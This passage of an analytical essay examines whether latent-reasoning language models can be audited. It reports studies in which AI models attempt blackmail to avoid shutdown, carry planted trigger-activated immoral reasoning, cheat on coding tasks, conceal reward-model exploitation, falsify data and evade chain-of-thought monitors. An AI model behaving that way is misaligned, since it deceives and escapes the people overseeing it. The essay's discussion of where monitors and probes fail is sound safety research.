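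Chang and colleagues found even less effect when they moved a whole sequence of latent thoughts into another problem. This changed 2.5% of the answers, compared with 95% when they moved written reasoning. They still describe the result as a successful transfer of a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of the swaps moved the output toward the other problem's answer. If this means that answer became more likely in 48.3% of the swaps, chance would produce about the same figure.

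Aswal and colleagues got a clearer effect with activation patching, a method that Liang and Pan also used. They ran the model on an original problem and on a partner problem with a different answer. They then inserted hidden states from the original run into the partner run and measured how far the output moved back towards the original:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})}{D_{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{partner}})}$$

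A value of 1 means the patched run gives the same output as the original, and 0 means the patch made no difference. On arithmetic with GPT-2, the measurements imply that inserting all the thoughts restored about 69% of the original output in Coconut and 48% in CODI. With Llama, the figures were about 20% for Coconut and 29% for CODI. For Coconut on ProsQA with GPT-2, the figure was only 7%.

A single early thought recovered about 40% in Coconut on GPT-2, while the sixth alone recovered 7%, so the effect can't come only from a finished answer stored in the last thought. The early thoughts probably matter more because all the later ones build on them.

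These vectors kept much of their influence in an unfamiliar problem, which is evidence against the idea that a thought is meaningless outside its original context. But a swap can fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. A thought from Mara's story might encode "eggs" as well as "12", while the stored keys and values at other positions still encode Tom's marbles. The model has never encountered this combination and may make errors with it, even if it represents 12 the same way in both stories.

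Zeroing a thought or amplifying part of it a hundredfold can also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. On Llama, the pause-vector model's answers to ProsQA problems stayed the same as the amplification increased, then suddenly changed at a factor of 100. Aswal and colleagues suspect the answers changed because the state had become too unlike anything the model normally produces.

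### Why the three studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Aswal and colleagues used the same methods on arithmetic and logic, and found that thoughts mattered much more for arithmetic. They trained a separate model for each task, so differences in training may have contributed. But Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, where they set one thought at a time to zero in versions of Coconut and CODI. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%.

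The base model matters too. In Li and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3 4B, stronger base models changed their answers less often. This may explain why removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers in Chang and colleagues' larger models, whereas Coconut on GPT-2 lost most of its accuracy. A stronger model may do more of the calculation while reading the question, as Coconut on Llama probably did.

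Zhang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues also reach different conclusions because they emphasize different measures. In both sets of experiments, thoughts from another problem rarely changed the answer, but written steps usually did. Chang and colleagues base their more favourable view on edits designed to change the answer and on the similarity between thoughts and written steps. Neither the edits nor the similarity shows that the model normally uses a thought as the step that a translator finds in it.

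There is fairly strong evidence that thoughts affect answers in small models doing arithmetic, so a recovered number may well be part of the calculation. For larger models and other tasks, an auditor could have an accurate translation and still learn little about how the model reached its answer.

### The same vector in different problems

The most direct test of context dependence would be to put one vector into many problems and compare its effects. No one seems to have published such a test with continuous thoughts. The swap experiments above usually pair each problem with one other and report an average, which could hide a vector that works in one problem but fails in another.

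The measures would also have to be more specific. In Mara's story, she has 12 eggs, uses 5 and has 7 left. If that 12 is moved into the problem about Tom's two bags of 10 marbles, and Tom loses 5 marbles, an answer of 7 could come from subtracting 5 from the 12 or from copying Mara's answer. If Tom loses 3 marbles instead, the results are easier to tell apart, because the correct answer is 17, subtracting from the 12 gives 9, and copying Mara's answer gives 7.

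| Answer to Tom's problem | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 9 | The model used 12 as the number of marbles |
| 7 | The vector brought Mara's final answer with it |
| 17 | The model ignored the vector or worked out 20 again |
| Another number | The vector meant something else here, or disrupted the model |

Only an answer of 9 would show that the vector kept its meaning as an intermediate step. The published swap experiments don't distinguish these cases. Zhang et al. counted changed and correct answers, so 9 and 7 would count the same. Chang et al. and Aswal et al. measured movement towards the other problem's output, so a model that used the 12 correctly and answered 9 might look like a failed transfer.

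Some findings come close to this test. Li and colleagues suggest that certain thoughts matter only for particular inputs, but each input produced its own vector. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a model for grid puzzles, the change in the hidden state from adding a cell depends strongly on which other cells are filled. Neither result shows how a model uses the same vector in different contexts. The clearest example of that is still the steering experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, in which the same push towards "yes" had opposite effects after two different conversations, but it used an ordinary chat model.

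A proper test would also need to distinguish a change of meaning from disruption. Researchers could replace Tom's thought with one from a third problem that also carries the number 20. If the answer stayed at 17, the model could tolerate a vector from another problem in that position. They could then insert thoughts carrying other numbers and check whether the answer changed to match each one, both in Tom's problem and in many others.

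## What happens as reasoning chains get longer

The fifth step of the argument is that errors grow along a chain of hidden reasoning. Most models in the continuous-thought experiments produced only six thoughts, so those results don't show how well anyone could read a chain of hundreds.

### Reading every step or catching one

If a tool reads each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it reads all of 100 steps correctly is

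$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. On average five readings would be wrong, and the auditor wouldn't know which five. For an even chance of a perfect result, the tool would have to be right 99.3% of the time at each step.

Now suppose the auditor only wants to know whether the model is planning something harmful. The plan shows at 20 positions, and the tool catches it at each one 30% of the time. The probability that it does so at least once is

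$$1 - 0.7^{20} \approx 0.999$$

or about 99.9%, although the tool misses the plan at most positions. If the chain doubles in length and the plan shows at twice as many positions, detection becomes even more likely, while the chance of a perfect reconstruction falls to about 0.004%.

Both results change if the errors are related. Suppose the positions fall into groups of five, and the tool reads each group either all correctly or all incorrectly. The 100 steps then count as only 20 independent readings, and the 20 positions as four. In the extreme case, one error affects every position.

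| How the tool's errors are related | All 100 steps correct | Plan caught at least once in 20 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Shared within groups of five | 36% | 76% |
| Shared by all positions | 95% | 30% |

Related errors therefore improve the poor odds of reconstruction but make detection less reliable. Context dependence is likely to cause such errors. The conversation about chakras reversed the readings of Lampinen and colleagues' truth probe for the whole topic, so twenty more readings on that topic would probably have repeated the mistake.

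The detection figure also leaves out false alarms. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps in written reasoning that changed a model's chance of reaching its answer. Testing hundreds of steps separately gave many false alarms. A standard correction removed them but made real effects harder to find, especially in longer chains.

If a tool wrongly flags 1% of harmless positions, it will raise at least one flag in 18% of harmless chains with 20 positions and in 99% of those with 500. With 20 positions, waiting for three flags before raising an alarm would cut false alarms to 0.1% and still catch the plan 96% of the time. But a harmless chain of 500 positions would produce about five flags, and a chain of the same length with a plan at 20 positions would produce about eleven. A longer chain helps the auditor only if the plan also shows at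 more positions.

### Why length might make each step harder to read

Later steps may be harder to read than earlier ones, because explaining the fortieth step may mean working through the 39 vectors before it. The calculations leave this out by assuming that every step is equally easy to read.

A single step may also span several positions. If three thoughts each held part of a result, a tool that reads one vector at a time could miss the result.

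Later steps may also be hard to read because they use shorthand defined much earlier. A model might set up a shorthand in its third thought and still use it in its three-hundredth. Similarly, someone doing a long calculation might write "let x be the number of eggs left" and then use x for pages, so a reader who starts on page nine can read every symbol without knowing what x stands for. No one has shown this in a long latent chain, but ordinary models do give things temporary meanings. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a long list of words alone made a model treat unrelated words as neighbours. If an auditor misreads the thought that sets up a shorthand, they may also misread every later step that uses it.

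On the other hand, the steps of a chain constrain one another. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, the logit lens's lists for two thoughts included 44 as well as the correct 40, and 74 as well as the correct 70. The wrong numbers are consistent with each other, since 30 + 44 = 74, but the question gives 5 minutes for each of 8 sudokus, which makes 40 minutes. An auditor who checks the readings against one another and against the question can correct some errors that the first calculation counted as final.

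### Longer problems and fewer visible steps

Liang and Pan tested the effect of length by giving small CODI models longer and longer chains of calculations. A problem with $n$ operations has $n - 1$ intermediate values before the answer. The table shows which of these values the researchers could read when each operation took the remainder after division by 50.

| Operations | Intermediate values | Values they could read |
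|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | All |
| 3 | 2 | All |
| 4 to 31 | 3 to 30 | Usually only the last one or two |

The researchers used both trained probes and the logit lens, and searched both the thoughts and the states at the question's numbers. Lack of room can't fully explain the incomplete chains, because a problem with four operations has three intermediate values and the model had six thoughts. On problems with 31 operations, varying the number of thoughts from one to 20, or the number of layers from two to seven, didn't produce a fuller chain either.

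Liang and Pan argue that the model stops working through every step, so there is less to find. Multiplying by some numbers, such as 10, turns different values into the same one, which discards information about earlier steps. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 do this, and about 93% of random problems have at least one of them among the last three multipliers. The model can then often get the answer from a rough summary of the early steps and the last few numbers. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables, some of which merged values.

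If this is right, an auditor who finds only the last two values has read the model correctly. But the model might also have kept earlier values in a form that neither tool could detect. In either case, a written solution would be a poor guide to what the model does on a long problem.

In the problems with two operations, all six thoughts showed the intermediate value, but these readings may not be independent, so an auditor who counted them as six separate confirmations would be too confident. Liang and Pan changed the second number in the question, which spoiled the answer, and then restored the hidden state at one position from the original run. Restoring the marker that opens the latent reasoning fully recovered the model's accuracy. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80%, and restoring the second recovered about 70%. Restoring any one of the later thoughts did not affect the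 answer, even though they still showed the value.

### Evidence from larger models

*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* warns that a long chain might also lose some of the information in the question. It proposes having a model turn the question into 16 latent vectors and then try to reproduce the question from those vectors alone. Before the model answers, 16 rounds of temporary training reduce the errors in the reproduction.

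On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B solved 22 with this method and 17 with a latent method that had no such check. The improvement suggests that lost information had caused some of the mistakes, but the evidence is indirect because nobody counted the missing conditions. The number of vectors was also fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that more information is lost in longer chains.

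In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team warned more generally in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, autonomous action and long chains of thought. The team's view carries weight because it had spent years on such techniques. But the warning groups length with three other difficulties, and it is a judgement about the field that includes no measurement of how accuracy falls as chains grow.

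The same document argues that partial understanding can be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its hidden states, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, without reconstructing the model's reasoning.

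Better design can also make detection work on long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on short inputs had an error rate of 2.53%. A probe trained on long inputs, of up to a million tokens, had a slightly lower error rate of 2.38%, but training on such inputs cost 22 times as much. One of the new designs averages its scores over a moving window and keeps the highest average, which should stop a long harmless text from drowning out a brief signal. These probes looked for one known property, so their success is little evidence about whether probes can read a whole chain.

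### Why written words help

When a model writes down a reasoning step, it must use tokens from a vocabulary it shares with people. Each token holds far less information than a hidden state could, and the next forward pass starts from that token. An auditor who has lost track of the hidden computation can therefore start again from the same token. Earlier hidden states still influence later ones through attention, but they can't extend a calculation indefinitely.

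A small vocabulary does not by itself make reasoning readable. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that reasons in short sequences of invented tokens from a small codebook. An auditor could list every token and count how often the model uses it, but the tokens have no established meaning outside the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that written reasoning is readable because models first learn words by imitating human text. Training a model to solve hard problems also affects which words it uses, and they warn that their argument weakens as this training increases.

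Their measure of the hidden computation between words, opaque serial depth, counts simple operations that have to happen one after another. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and a text of $T$ tokens, it is at most

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. At the model's maximum length the total is 11,662.

Sheffield and colleagues use a similar measure. For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate

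$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the smallest GPT-2, this comes to about 800. A thousand continuous thoughts would bring this small model to about 800,000. Among open models that reason in words, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000, and OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

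These figures depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces text by revising a draft over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 if the information passed between revisions is unreadable, 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary model. If that information is readable, the depth is at most 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the same issue about continuous thoughts, since these can sometimes be read with the logit lens.

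Sheffield and colleagues use a rule about training to decide whether a written token counts as readable. It does if the model first learned to produce it from human-understandable material, nobody has added tokens with other meanings, and developers have not retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training a model. But by design, the depth stays the same if the chain of thought later becomes garbled.

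A word can also count as readable without containing any of the reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* cites an experiment in which replacing written reasoning with meaningless filler kept much of the benefit on some tasks. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute, but it doesn't lengthen the longest hidden calculation.

### When written words take on private meanings

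Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the model writes on the way. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this reward sets no limit on how far a model's language can move away from human language. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of solutions does set a limit. They measure the drift of a model $\pi$ as

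$$\text{drift}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is a question and the two distributions cover both the reasoning and the answer. They also prove that, for any cap on drift, some higher cap would allow a higher reward, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance.

That conclusion goes further than the proof. A model that becomes more certain of the right answer assigns less and less probability to the wrong answers people sometimes give, so its measured drift grows without limit even if every sentence is plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone. They reply that if a model solved problems people can't solve while still writing what people would write, its words must have changed meaning. But it could also use ordinary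 words to write a correct solution that nobody had thought of.

Sullivan and Koller's experiments give more direct evidence. They trained three small models on GSM8K, either by rewarding correct answers or by having the models imitate written solutions. Three other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, the readers guessed less accurately when the reasoning came from the reward-trained version, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. One reward-trained Llama model referred to the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog.

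There was almost no difference for Qwen. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller think that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems, which is also when developers most need this kind of training. The evidence so far comes from three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems.

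Separate training runs also diverged. Reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma were worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained on written solutions, so a second model with the same training may be a poor interpreter of the first model's reasoning.

Larger models show signs of the same problem. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found illegible passages in the otherwise valid reasoning of leading models. Removing these passages considerably lowered performance, so they seem to have been useful. However, *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) found a drawback to very terse text. Stronger compression of the material a model had to read often led the model to write a longer chain of thought.

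Ordinary words with new meanings may be harder to notice than gibberish. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked the reasoning of the company's o3 model through part of its training. The model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at first. As training went on, it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the scenario it had been given. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. The evaluation organization METR found that in GPT-5's reasoning, "Redwood", the name of one AI safety organization, could refer to almost anything related to AI safety or testing.

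A translator who always gave "watchers" the same meaning would have become less accurate as training continued, just as a fixed reading of a vector can fail when its context changes. But the researchers could collect sentences that contained the word and work out its meaning from the surrounding English. A chain of continuous thoughts doesn't provide any surrounding English.

Readability scores may not catch such changes. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers publish an average score from 0, for unintelligible reasoning, to 4, for reasoning that is easy to follow. They note that OpenAI recently published "plain-language interpretations" next to some of its agents' reasoning, and a low score would flag text that needs them. But a reader who misunderstood a sentence about "watchers" could still give it a 4. *Measuring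 Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a test that might reveal the problem. A weaker model continues a partly finished chain, and it should make more mistakes if it takes an important word in the wrong sense.

Even when every word has its usual meaning, a reader may not know which steps matter. Du and colleagues compared two sentences from one model's solution to a geometry problem. They had the model continue the solution many times from each point and measured how often it reached the solution's final answer. That chance didn't change after the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem's set-up, but it rose from about 52% to 94% after the model wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Language models used to judge the steps from the text alone, including some trained for the task, often failed to identify the important ones, especially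 in solutions that ended in a correct answer.

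## Auditing a model whose reasoning is partly unwritten

The purpose of an audit determines how much of a model's reasoning the auditor has to recover. The auditor may want to reconstruct the reasoning, for instance to learn why a model recommended the wrong dose of a drug, or may only want to detect a harmful aim. A developer about to release a model would like to go further and certify that it has no such aim. Context dependence affects these three goals very differently.

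### Reconstructing, detecting and certifying

To reconstruct a model's reasoning, an auditor has to read every step that matters correctly. If a hidden state encodes the number 12 but not what is being counted, the auditor has to find that context in the transcript or by rerunning the model. This is much harder when the missing context is also a series of unreadable vectors.

Detection can succeed with far less. Let $s(c)$ be the probability that a tool reveals the aim in context $c$. If an auditor tests $n$ contexts and the results are independent, the probability of catching the aim at least once is

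$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - s(c_i)\big)$$

Suppose a tool fails completely in three of five contexts and works half the time in the other two. If its results in those two are independent, trying it in all five gives a 75% chance of catching the aim at least once. A detector only has to respond differently when the aim is present; it doesn't have to put a hidden state into words.

The same tool can't certify a model, because the model could have an aim that is active only in the three contexts where the tool fails. Certification depends on the lowest value of $s(c)$ across every context in which the model might be used after release, including those the auditor never thought of. Lampinen and colleagues' truth probe, whose readings reversed in some conversations, could help an auditor find a problem but not rule one out.

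A clean audit is still some evidence. If $p$ is the probability of a harmful aim before the audit, $s$ is the probability that the audit finds an aim that exists, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{aim} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim before an audit, an audit that finds nothing lowers that chance to 1.1% if it detects 90% of such aims, and to 5.3% if it detects half. But developers can measure this detection rate, $s$, only on models with aims they already know about, usually because they planted them.

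### A planted aim in continuous thoughts

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) planted immoral reasoning in a model that reasons in vectors. The training data consisted of short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral course of action. For each story, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning. Ramjee trained GPT-2 on this data with Coconut's method, which replaces written steps in stages with vectors called continuous thoughts. Some prompts also included one or both of two trigger tokens.

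The first trigger was paired with immoral reasoning, and the second let the model act on that reasoning. The table shows what each combination of triggers meant in training and how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers to be moral on 1,000 new stories.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
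| First only | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Second only | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

When only the first trigger is present, the model looks harmless but will do harm as soon as the second appears. Ramjee calls this state "armed" and defines it by the model's behaviour, so the definition doesn't depend on translating the vectors.

The detector was a set of simple probes, one for each of six continuous thoughts. Ramjee trained them to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, which lead the model to different answers. Ramjee then tested whether they could distinguish prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with none, though the model gives moral answers to nearly all of these. Accuracy on this test was 89.4% at the first thought and fell at every later one, reaching 58.3% at the sixth. Guessing would give 50%. Ramjee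 suggests that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it to produce a moral answer.

A simpler explanation that fits the same figures is that the probes could have learned to recognize traces of the first trigger token, which appeared in every armed prompt and no others. Those traces might well be clearest in the first thought and fade afterwards. Testing a third trigger that had no effect on the reasoning would help to separate the two explanations, because a probe for immoral reasoning should not respond to it.

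The probes transferred to new stories and to a condition they had not been trained on, but the model, the triggers and the kind of story stayed the same. Ramjee notes that larger models, other designs and aims that were not planted may behave differently. The probes would also be too inaccurate for routine monitoring. If one chain in a thousand were armed and the first probe had equal false positive and false negative rates, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

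The sixth probe shows how context dependence can make a detector fail. It was right 88.7% of the time on the comparison used in training, so it had found a direction that correlated with the first trigger when the second was also present. Without the second trigger, that direction was a poor indicator of whether the model was armed. An auditor who had checked the probe only on openly harmful answers would have trusted it too much.

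### What audits with the lens have found

Audits of large models have so far used tools that put hidden states into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, includes several audits with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a hidden state tends to make a model produce. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

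To find out whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test, the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from its hidden states. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 afterward. It also wrote that the scenario was a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%, but this is weaker evidence because the model might need the removed directions to write those words. In most runs after the removal, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

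Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models that other researchers had deliberately made misaligned. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests and made its replies begin with "I", the lens often showed words like "secretly" and "fraud". It almost never showed such words for a clean version of the model. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of a problem. The model's misalignment was specific to coding, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

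The same words appeared in a version of the model that had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet rewarded for cheating. The lens may therefore have picked up the content of those documents as well as the model's disposition to cheat. Later safety training weakened the signal without removing it.

The second model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words on all kinds of prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word. However, the researchers knew which words to count, whereas an auditor who suspected nothing would have had to notice them among many harmless ones.

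### Audits with natural language autoencoders

In the blackmail test, the model usually wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down, using the natural language autoencoder, which describes a hidden state in free text. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the description of the hidden state at any of them mentioned a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 it never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations.

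Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They pushed the hidden states towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. The measured awareness of being tested mostly changed as expected, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

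These results support comparisons between tests but not the absolute figures. Flagging a response if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test magnifies small errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the rule would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. The method can also miss awareness, since on the blackmail test it detected less than appeared in the model's written output. Even states right next to the written suspicion gave descriptions that didn't mention it, so an auditor's findings depend on which positions they read.

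Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a complete audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. It had learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent questioned the target and investigated it with various tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting known biases. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

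This is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed. If an audit finds 13% of hidden aims, then by the formula above, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one only from 10% to 8.8%. This slightly understates the value of the audit, since an agent that missed the root cause may still have noticed odd behaviour.

The results also depended on the layer, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer included particular biases but never the idea of reward models. And because the autoencoder began as a copy of the target, it had already learned some of the content of the invented documents and might have reproduced it when a state contained only a hint of it. That hardly matters for this audit, because the content came from the target's training either way, but content reproduced like this wouldn't show that the target was using it at that moment.

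When agents could search the documents from the target's early training, plain text search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. A real model's training data may not contain anything so easy to find.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two translators by having an AI investigator use each one's readings to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. With the lens, the investigator did about as well as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and clearly worse on the other two. In one of those two, the model answered an English message in Russian, and the autoencoder showed signs of Russian at early positions where the lens showed none. The comparison favours the autoencoder because the correct answers came from earlier work with it.

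The autoencoder generates around 500 tokens for each state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The lens needs much less compute, so a developer could use it to screen many transcripts and then use the autoencoder on the suspicious ones.

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for monitoring but decline to call it sufficient, because it can miss automatic behaviour and concepts with no single-token name. In effect, they claim that it can detect problems, but not that it can certify a model as free of them. All of these audits were of models that reason in words, so they don't show how either tool would perform on a long chain of continuous thoughts.

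### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Unwritten reasoning became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, or looping, and describes the report's source as an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development.

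OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Raschka thinks a looped design is highly likely but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well.

OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what Astra did, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score rewards the monitor for catching the behaviour when it occurs and for not reporting it when it doesn't:

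$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flagged everything would score zero. OpenAI varied what the monitor could read and compared the two models at similar output lengths.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
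| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. In three kinds of task, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more. The gap remained in two others, where a change OpenAI made to the task shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change.

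When OpenAI prevented the models from writing any reasoning, Astra could do far more than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that it may manage tasks about ten times as long this way. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning much more often. When its chains ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When told not to think about a trivia question, it described a mug on a sunlit desk and then answered correctly.

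Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that instructed it to, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from such artificial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The overview also concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

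Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found that a near-final version of Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model is aligned.

### Alarm and replies

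Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with a string of expletives. Part of the alarm was about precedent. Hashim explains that some researchers think no company should give up any monitorability for performance, because others would follow. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) also describes a worry about a step towards models with opaque reasoning.

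Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but attributed this to causes unrelated to changes in architecture. The dispute divided people who had recently agreed. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had coauthored a 2025 paper asking developers to report on the monitorability of their models.

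The claim about depth answers the most extreme worry, that a model could run through thousands of continuous thoughts without writing anything down. A model that can perform at most twice as many successive steps as GPT-4 before writing a word still has to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation.

But depth limits how many steps a model can take, and is a poor measure of how much it does with them. If the tenfold estimate is right, Astra's ability to reason without writing grew much more than its depth did. Outsiders also can't convert the ratio into a number of layers, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design. And the claim doesn't address the precedent, since a company that runs a model's layers twice today could run them ten times in a later model.

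Raschka offers a more ordinary explanation for the shorter reasoning. A better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar results, and he doubts that anyone finds Sol much less interpretable because it writes less. This is a good reason not to attribute all of the shortening to looping. But the missing text can still matter to a monitor that relies on it, even if the model didn't need to write it.

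In November, OpenAI published a fuller account, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The researchers examined two indirect measures of monitorability: what a model can do without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. They found that a model can do more without writing its reasoning as it gets better at predicting text, and also with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

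This supports Pachocki's view that the trend would continue without recurrence. It also partly supports the critics, because some architectural changes do add to unwritten reasoning. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI is "quite confident" in the system card that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but doesn't rule out architecture as a cause of Astra's greater ability without a chain of thought.

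### Separating the causes

Context dependence is only one possible reason why a model is hard to audit, and OpenAI measured a different one for Astra. The monitors in the system card read Astra's words and actions, not its hidden states, and they had difficulty mainly because there was less to read.

A standard way of splitting a difference between two averages separates this effect from others. Let $p_A(\ell)$ be the share of Astra's chains that have length $\ell$, and $m_A(\ell)$ the monitor's average success on them. With $p_S$ and $m_S$ for Sol, the difference in overall success is

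$$\underbrace{\sum_\ell \big[p_A(\ell) - p_S(\ell)\big]\, m_S(\ell)}_{\text{shorter chains}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_\ell p_A(\ell)\,\big[m_A(\ell) - m_S(\ell)\big]}_{\text{less informative chains of the same length}}$$

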